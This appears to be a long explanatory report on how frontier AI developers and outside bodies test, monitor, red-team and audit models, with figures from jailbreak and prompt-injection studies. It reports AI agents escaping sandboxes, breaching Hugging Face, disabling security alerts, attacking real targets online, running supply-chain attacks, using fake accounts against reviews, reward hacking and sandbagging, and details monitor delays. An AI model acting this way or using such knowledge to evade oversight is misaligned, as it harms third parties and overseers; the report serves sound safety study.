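In the research stage, the developer knows least about how the model will behave, so it mainly needs evidence that the model can't escape containment. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. It also tracks signs of misconduct during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

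A model can damage much more when it is deployed internally. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's staff can connect it to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. A sandbox offers less protection in this setting, so the developer needs evidence that the model stays within its limits when it has real permissions. Few people would have thought to test for one failure OpenAI reports, in which an agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering the alerts too.

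Before external deployment, the developer needs evidence about whether the safeguards hold when outsiders deliberately attack them, and how much harm the model could help cause if the safeguards fail. The capability thresholds and jailbreak tests that OpenAI used for Astra address these questions.

Each review must rely on evidence from more limited conditions. Developers can't run the full test to prove that a model is safe to test, so they start with a smaller run or a tighter sandbox and extrapolate. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it did smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The extrapolation can fail if a larger model behaves in a new way. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration for a similar reason. It says the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability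 makes them hard to match to the standards of aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

OpenAI also conducts the reviews itself. In its post, it says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, but does not promise that it will. OpenAI has separately agreed to let embedded evaluators into the company.

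### Stopping a model that has already escaped

Since a review can be wrong, OpenAI also monitors models while they work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes track a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reads the whole transcript before deciding whether to alert a person. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

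OpenAI replayed its recordings of the July incident through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a monitor.

An incident on 20 September is better evidence because it happened live. Isolation failed when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this only afterwards, though within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

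OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, through a system called Control Room, but most of the delay comes before the order. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, an alert could take 30 minutes to appear, and staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour, which is a long time for a model that can break into other systems.

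### What monitoring finds after release

Monitoring can continue after release. A failure too rare to show up in testing may happen several times a day once millions of people use the model, and a monitor that catches only half of the cases will soon detect some. The developer can then study those cases, change the safeguards and write new tests, although some users will already have been exposed to the failure.

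After release, users also find abilities that testers missed. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that developers should allow for this when they set their thresholds.

Developers can use the same data to check their earlier tests. OpenAI compared how models responded to warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. If they were behaving well for the testers, one would expect the opposite. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so tests like this may be more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will misbehave.

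A monitor can miss misconduct it doesn't recognise, and a rare failure may take months to appear. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the developer from learning what the model would have done next. These limits are much more serious for models with published weights. The developer can't see what people do with copies on their own computers, so it has to base its decision to publish almost entirely on what it learned beforehand.

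## What does adversarial red teaming find that standard tests miss?

A standard safety test sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. After a refusal, someone determined to get a harmful answer will reword the request, invent an innocent reason for it or spread it over several messages. Red teamers do the same, so they find failures that appear only when an attacker persists.

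Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from five companies, comparing attacks made in 30,090 single requests with attacks made over 1,456 longer conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against five of the models.

| Model | Single requests | Longer conversations |
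|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |

On single-request scores alone, GPT-5.4 ranks slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Nova Micro is last by a wide margin. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 4.6 ranks ahead of GPT-5.4, and Nova Micro does much better than Gemini and Grok. Settings matter too, because turning on Grok's reasoning cut its attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that showed this kind of variation. Cisco concludes that companies need protection outside the model. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion as a security vendor, but the change in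 ranking doesn't depend on it.

Anthropic made a similar criticism in its November paper on simulated conversations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Anthropic recommends judging the whole conversation and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate. This standard is stricter, partly because longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, about 5% of five-reply conversations would fail.

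The paper also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well without directing anyone to support. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also wants them to check AI judges against human experts, since, according to Business Standard, a judge may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

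Simulated conversations still give a rate that developers can compare between models, whereas red teaming mainly produces examples of failure.

### How an exercise is run

The organisers first choose a target, either the model alone or a finished product with its filters and monitors. They also decide whether one forbidden answer counts as a failure or whether attackers must find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of malicious requests. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because someone planning an attack will probably need help with many steps.

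The definition of a jailbreak can change the result of red teaming. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. OpenAI counted individual requests and tested the model without its filters, and its own jailbreak prompts got past Sol's refusals on about four in ten forbidden cyber requests.

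Graders must also decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters that Anthropic developed to block jailbreaks, describes one method. An AI judge checks whether the answer covers a minimum number of topics from a list of what a full answer should include, and considers whether it offers concrete steps. This helps exclude answers that sound cooperative but contain little of use.

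Attackers may be specialists, a paid crowd or automated systems, and many exercises combine them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the red team at Britain's AISI used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a dangerous request, until the model complied. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles a member of a paid crowd, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who earned $10,000 in almost a year by entering more than 1,000 challenges.

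FAR.AI's results suggest that human skill still adds a lot to automated attacks. Its software combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks each on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Another 500 attacks, built with expert guidance, produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. But automated methods are improving, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced one that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

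Access and time also affect what red teamers find. In July 2025 the American government's testing center, then called CAISI, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Early access had helped the team understand how the product was built. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use either. The team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. A test that examined each flaw separately could easily have missed the combined attack.

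After the developer tries to fix what the red team found, someone needs to attack the repaired system, but this doesn't always happen. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

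Fixes also need checking in later models. OpenAI reran old jailbreaks against Astra to see whether they still failed. But Astra's successors, the GPT-6.2 models OpenAI released in November, were less resistant to jailbreaks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response, and notes that this only partly mitigated the problem.

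### A month of attacks on AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a much larger exercise, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan ran it on its public platform, with sponsorship from AISI and several leading developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had simulated tools and had to follow rules, such as not showing one patient's medical records to another patient.

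Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes. Around 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 rule violations, and every model failed repeatedly.

Attacks succeeded much more often when participants hid instructions in material the agent had to read, such as a web page or a log file. These attacks, called indirect prompt injections, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than a forbidden answer, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. Testing only with requests typed into a chat window would have missed most of this weakness.

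The competition provides excellent examples of failure, but its success rates are harder to interpret. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper's overall success rate is 12.7% because the researchers divided by user sessions, which can each contain many attempts. The rates also depend on the participants' skill and choices. For instance, OpenAI's o3 was added late in the competition, which may have made it look more vulnerable than it was.

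The organisers therefore turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a fixed test and ran it on 19 models. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios after ten. These figures are useful for comparing how well models withstand good attacks, but they don't estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

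Even that comparison becomes less useful once developers train their models on the same attacks. The organisers planned to keep the test private and add new attacks from later competitions. To deal with the same problem, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test from an attacking model that it didn't use to produce training data.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports a follow-up competition with 464 participants and 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of those on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of those on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below the 27.1% from 2025, but the participants, scenarios and ways of counting differed, so the drop doesn't establish that agents became safer.

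Gray Swan later used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions to test Astra and Sol for OpenAI. It estimated that, in a given scenario, at least one of 15 attempts would have an 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra and a 27.0% chance against Sol. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's higher figure for Astra suggests that competitors' attacks are harder to resist than those in OpenAI's test, although the scenarios also differed.

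### How long it takes an expert to break through

AISI also records how much expert time an attack requires. When it tested four models in 2024, all gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases after researchers repeated basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If every model fails nearly every time, the failure rate can't show which is harder to break.

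UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system within 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

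The improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, AISI's red-team lead, said jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI also found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

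AISI lists Anthropic's constitutional classifiers among the measures that preceded the improvement in biology. Red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the original version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, which Anthropic tested with red teamers organised through the security company HackerOne. AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI also attacked various versions. Using several groups makes it less likely that they will all overlook the same weakness.

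The thousands of hours aren't directly comparable with AISI's seven hours. A trial's total counts every participant's time, regardless of their skill or how often they repeated each other's ideas, while AISI measured how long experts needed to succeed. AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including those with the strongest safeguards.

### What to conclude when nobody gets in

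Suppose a team of experts attacks a system for h hours and finds nothing. If the team had the same chance λ of success in each hour, the probability of this result would be e^(−λh). Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/h, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

After 60 hours without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.05 an hour, or one success every 20 hours on average. The developer can't claim that an expert would need at least 60 hours to succeed, because the result is still compatible with an average of 20 hours.

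Now suppose the system is much stronger and takes an average of 1,000 expert hours to break. A 60-hour exercise would find nothing 94% of the time. But if 1,000 equally skilled people each tried for two hours after release, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded, and that person could share the method with everyone else.

The calculation covers only attackers like the ones in the exercise. A person who knows a new technique, has the model's weights or can run thousands of automated attempts may have a much higher chance of success in each hour. The chance also changes over time, since attackers learn about a system and may later run out of ideas.

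The effort needed to break a system is still more informative than a pass or fail. Both systems in AISI's comparison would have failed, which would have hidden a roughly 40-fold difference in the time an expert needed. But one timed attack on each system is weak evidence. If both were equally hard to break and the chance of success were constant throughout each attack, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. Better evidence for AISI's conclusion is that a known attack worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack.

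Organisers can also measure effort in money. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its search found none for Claude Fable 5 or Sol, and it puts the cost for those models above $14,200. By the reasoning above, finding none would also be compatible with an average cost of about $4,700, which is still about 80 times the cost for Grok.

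FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum. The search used only techniques that were already public, so a new technique could still break the two models that withstood it. Making one model expensive to break also gives the public limited protection if an attacker can switch to another that costs $58 to break.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed exercises and research and found significant disagreement about what red teaming means and what role it should play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but they object to presenting it as a remedy for every risk, which they think verges on "security theater", a display that provides little actual protection.

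The worry is reasonable because a company can truthfully announce that it red-teamed a model even if only two people spent an afternoon on it. Readers learn almost nothing from the announcement unless the company also states who attacked, what they attacked, how long they had and what happened to the flaws they found. Feffer and Sinha propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

Red teaming began in military war games as a way to question an entire plan, and cybersecurity specialists later adopted it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI companies now focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. A red team could spend weeks trying to make a customer-service agent say something offensive without asking whether the agent should be able to issue refunds.

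Microsoft's red team responds to some of these doubts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The paper describes attacks on complete products as well as the underlying models, and it includes case studies and the framework the team uses to decide which threats to examine. This is good evidence that red teaming can be a serious engineering practice, but weaker evidence about the safety of any particular product, since the team works for the company that sells it.

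Disclosure by developers has improved in some respects. OpenAI's report on Astra includes Gray Swan's outside result alongside its own tests, and OpenAI disclosed the decline in GPT-6.2. But AISI doesn't name the two systems in its comparison, so a customer can't use the 10-minute result to avoid the weaker one. The choice of attack can also make a report misleading. In November 2026 UK AISI described a case where this choice could undermine claims that a monitor was reliable.

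### Gray Swan's public tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the first results. Attackers given up to 15 attempts at prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, 94.3% of the time. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure.

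The tracker also measures reward hacking, the kind of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With so few scenarios, the large gaps are more reliable than the small ones, because a few differently designed tasks could change the order at the top.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But Forbes reports that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose models it is now ranking or may rank. Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker and a filter that blocks harmful answers, both trained on data from its competitions. Results showing that models are vulnerable help sell these products. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

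These interests don't show that the rankings are wrong. Nvidia's model came last for prompt injection, even though Nvidia helped to develop 12 new benchmarks that Gray Swan released alongside the tracker. Outsiders could better judge the results if another group ran the same attacks and got similar rates, but publishing the attacks would let developers train against them and give criminals working examples. Gray Swan could avoid much of this problem by sharing the attacks privately with a government institute, as the organisers of the 2026 competition did with AISI and CAISI.

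## What does an external audit examine, and how much access does it need?

An external auditor needs to see which models a company runs besides its public one, what its staff already knew about the public model's failures, and whether anyone followed the company's own rules before the launch. Outsiders can learn how a public model fails by attacking it, but they can't see any of this without the company's cooperation. Most disputes about auditing are therefore about how much the company must show and what the auditor may publish afterwards.

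### Testing a model, reviewing a report, checking a company

Outside testers can confirm what a model does under the conditions of the test. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over the network's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

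AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test confirms a claim about what the models can do in one network, but it can't confirm that OpenAI's safeguards work or that OpenAI isn't using a riskier model internally.

Outsiders can also review a developer's risk report, which describes the dangers of its models and explains why the company considers them acceptable. Reviewers can confirm that the evidence supports this conclusion or point out where it doesn't. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November. Reviewers may see more than the public does. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

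This kind of review can catch weak reasoning, such as Anthropic's earlier reliance on a survey of 16 employees. However, the reviewers mostly work from what the company gives them. They can judge whether the documents support the conclusion, but they can't easily tell whether the company left out one that would undermine it.

The least common kind of assessment checks whether a company does what it says it does. A company might claim that it monitors every internal use of a model, or that no model reaches its staff before a safety review. To check such claims, outsiders need to examine records, question staff and test the safeguards themselves. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at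 Anthropic in March. These exercises tested whether a safeguard works, but not whether the company uses it everywhere it claims to.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies instead of individual models. METR asked whether the AI agents that companies used internally could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model, so it can cover internal models that a check before release would miss. The assessment still relies partly on information from the companies.

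### From queries to company records

Black-box access, the lowest level, lets an auditor send prompts to a model and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system provides concrete evidence about it, whereas a description may be wrong. Auditors can use the same method on any model, repeat it easily, and avoid some of the risks of seeing the company's secrets.

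The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is hard to accept for current models, which often recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. One of the two further kinds of access it describes is white-box access, which lets an auditor examine and use the model's internals, including its weights and its activity while it runs. The auditor can then calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, rather than guess which wording might get past a refusal. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether hidden abilities appear.

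The other kind, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results. This information helps an auditor decide where to look. Suppose training has accidentally taught a model to behave badly whenever a certain phrase appears. An auditor who can only query the model would have to guess the phrase, while one with the training data might find it by searching.

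The two papers are compatible. Auditors need to query the model to get direct evidence of its behaviour, but if queries are all they have, they can easily miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions.

Companies have good reason to limit access, because a leak could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. Attackers also target outside testers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

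Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as giving auditors monitored laptops, having them work on the company's premises, or letting only a few members of the team see the most sensitive material. Buyers already use similar arrangements to inspect a business before a merger. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise prepare its next model for those tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that keeps both the model and the test private, but only on small systems that weren't in real use.

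### Four teams look for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a model's concealed aim. The study began with a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The model being trained learns to produce answers that score well, so it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of being helpful.

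The researchers taught a model about a list of supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws on the list that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the reward model rather than just a few odd habits.

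Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, didn't. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and testing its behaviour.

This supports the argument by Casper and colleagues, but an experiment with four teams and one model is too small to show how much of the difference came from access rather than skill or luck. The training data was also unusually helpful, since it contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. If a model picks up a bad aim by accident, its training data may contain no such evidence.

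In the later auditing game for sandbagging, the blue team misjudged most of the models even though it could study their internal activity, and the most successful method required training the models. Access to the weights is therefore less useful if the agreement forbids the auditor from changing them, and even full access can't make up for a lack of reliable methods.

### Four levels of assurance

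Audits vary so much in depth that a company could use the word "audit" for either three weeks of queries or three years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit provides. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors can see and do | Time and cost | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
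| **AAL-1, limited** | Query several versions, with filters on or off; read selected documents; interview key staff | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need expert elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Examine some model internals, training logs and decision records; repeat some of the company's tests; interview staff across departments | Months at least; $1 million or more | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; long-running concealment |
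| **AAL-3, high** | Examine any model, record or decision; monitor training and deployment continuously | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Use tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

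Each higher level requires less trust in the company. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. They might conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks of queries that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and could confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. They still assume that the records they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

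An AAL-3 audit would catch most deception, but it depends on working monitoring equipment and at least one honest, competent auditor. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. They intend AAL-4 for situations without even that much trust, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

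In January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready to use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 might become possible by the middle of the year, with investment in protecting companies' secrets and standardising audit methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and tentatively put them at early and late 2027 respectively, only if significant investment began soon. One obstacle is the difficulty of tracking a company's use of computing power reliably enough to rule out a large secret training run. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

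Even at the levels that auditors can reach, their findings can go out of date. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so an audit that takes months may describe a model the company has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They would use periodic deep reviews to examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review, and automated checks would watch for changes in between.

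### Embedded evaluators: the promise and the negotiations

An embedded evaluator can follow a company as it changes, without starting again for each model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how Anthropic trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, because outsiders otherwise have to take the company's word.

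Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

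Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, although it would remove confidential information. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff could talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

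Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture, or basic design, of its models. It can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

Only METR has this level of access so far. Anthropic set up two lower tiers for other evaluators:

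| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| **First**, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| **Second** | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some removals |
| **Third**, METR only | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio's task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs approval to publish its review, so readers can't tell whether a critical one would have reached them. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterward. A trial period is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it restricts evaluators most at the start, when the company knows least about what they'll say.

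### Does METR have an employee's access?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised the companies' original commitment to give evaluators full, employee-like access as excellent, but argues that they haven't fully kept it. He thinks the access they do give is still useful. In his view, even a well-meaning company with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect, which makes real access expensive and annoying to provide.

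The published terms partly support him. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the information, after internal approval, when it matters enough. An ordinary employee may not see everything either, so "employee-like" access needn't be unlimited. But an auditor who has to ask the company for relevant evidence is in a weaker position than one who has direct access to it.

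The missing information could matter. When OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than earlier models, it said it was quite confident that architectural changes weren't the main cause. If Anthropic made a similar claim about one of its models, METR would need details of the architecture to check it properly.

METR still has much more access than it had before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI consisted of informal trials, with no formal agreements or commitments on access. The new arrangement offers much of what AAL-2 requires on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, but it falls short of AAL-3, under which auditors could examine any system, process or decision. Access doesn't guarantee that the team will use it well, so METR's published findings will be better evidence of the audit's quality than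 the terms of the agreement.

OpenAI's practice is less clear. METR and Redwood had considerable access for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack and their later test of OpenAI's monitoring, but these were short projects. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, drawing on Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. That is reassuring about the findings, but emphasis also affects how readers see an incident.

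In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, calls for independent checks, but RBC-Ukraine notes that it doesn't explain how to conduct them. Mowshowitz supports such requirements but doubts they will have much force. He thinks a company that wanted to game its risk report could do so, and that an outsider might at most notice. The developer's power to choose and pay its auditors may add to this problem.

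### Protection for independent researchers

Many researchers study AI models without an agreement with the company. They use the same public service as everyone else, which gives them more independence but less protection. Someone looking for jailbreaks to report may send the same prompts as a criminal, so the company could close their account or take legal action. Fear of this may stop people from doing or publishing such research.

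RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent assessments, wide access to models and protection from retaliation by AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", rules that protect people who do safety research or auditing in good faith. Governments could write these rules into law, and developers could adopt them voluntarily. The protection would apply only to people who follow established good practice, and anyone harmed by the research should still be able to hold someone responsible.

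An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows why those conditions matter. AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went onto the live internet and targeted real people or organisations without authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its cyber classifiers off, took two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

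AISI is a government institute with specialist staff, and its AI agents still acted against strangers. A rule that excused all well-intentioned testing could leave people targeted in such an incident without compensation. A narrower rule could protect someone who jailbreaks a chatbot and reports the result, while requiring stricter precautions from anyone who runs agents that can attack other computers.

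### What AISI found in Astra, and when

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and UK AISI published a fuller evaluation on 28 September. It again used simulated security challenges to see whether the model would attack software outside the task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants harmful code in a program or component that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often the models completed one:

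| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

Astra also used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission before attacking, but Astra often did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

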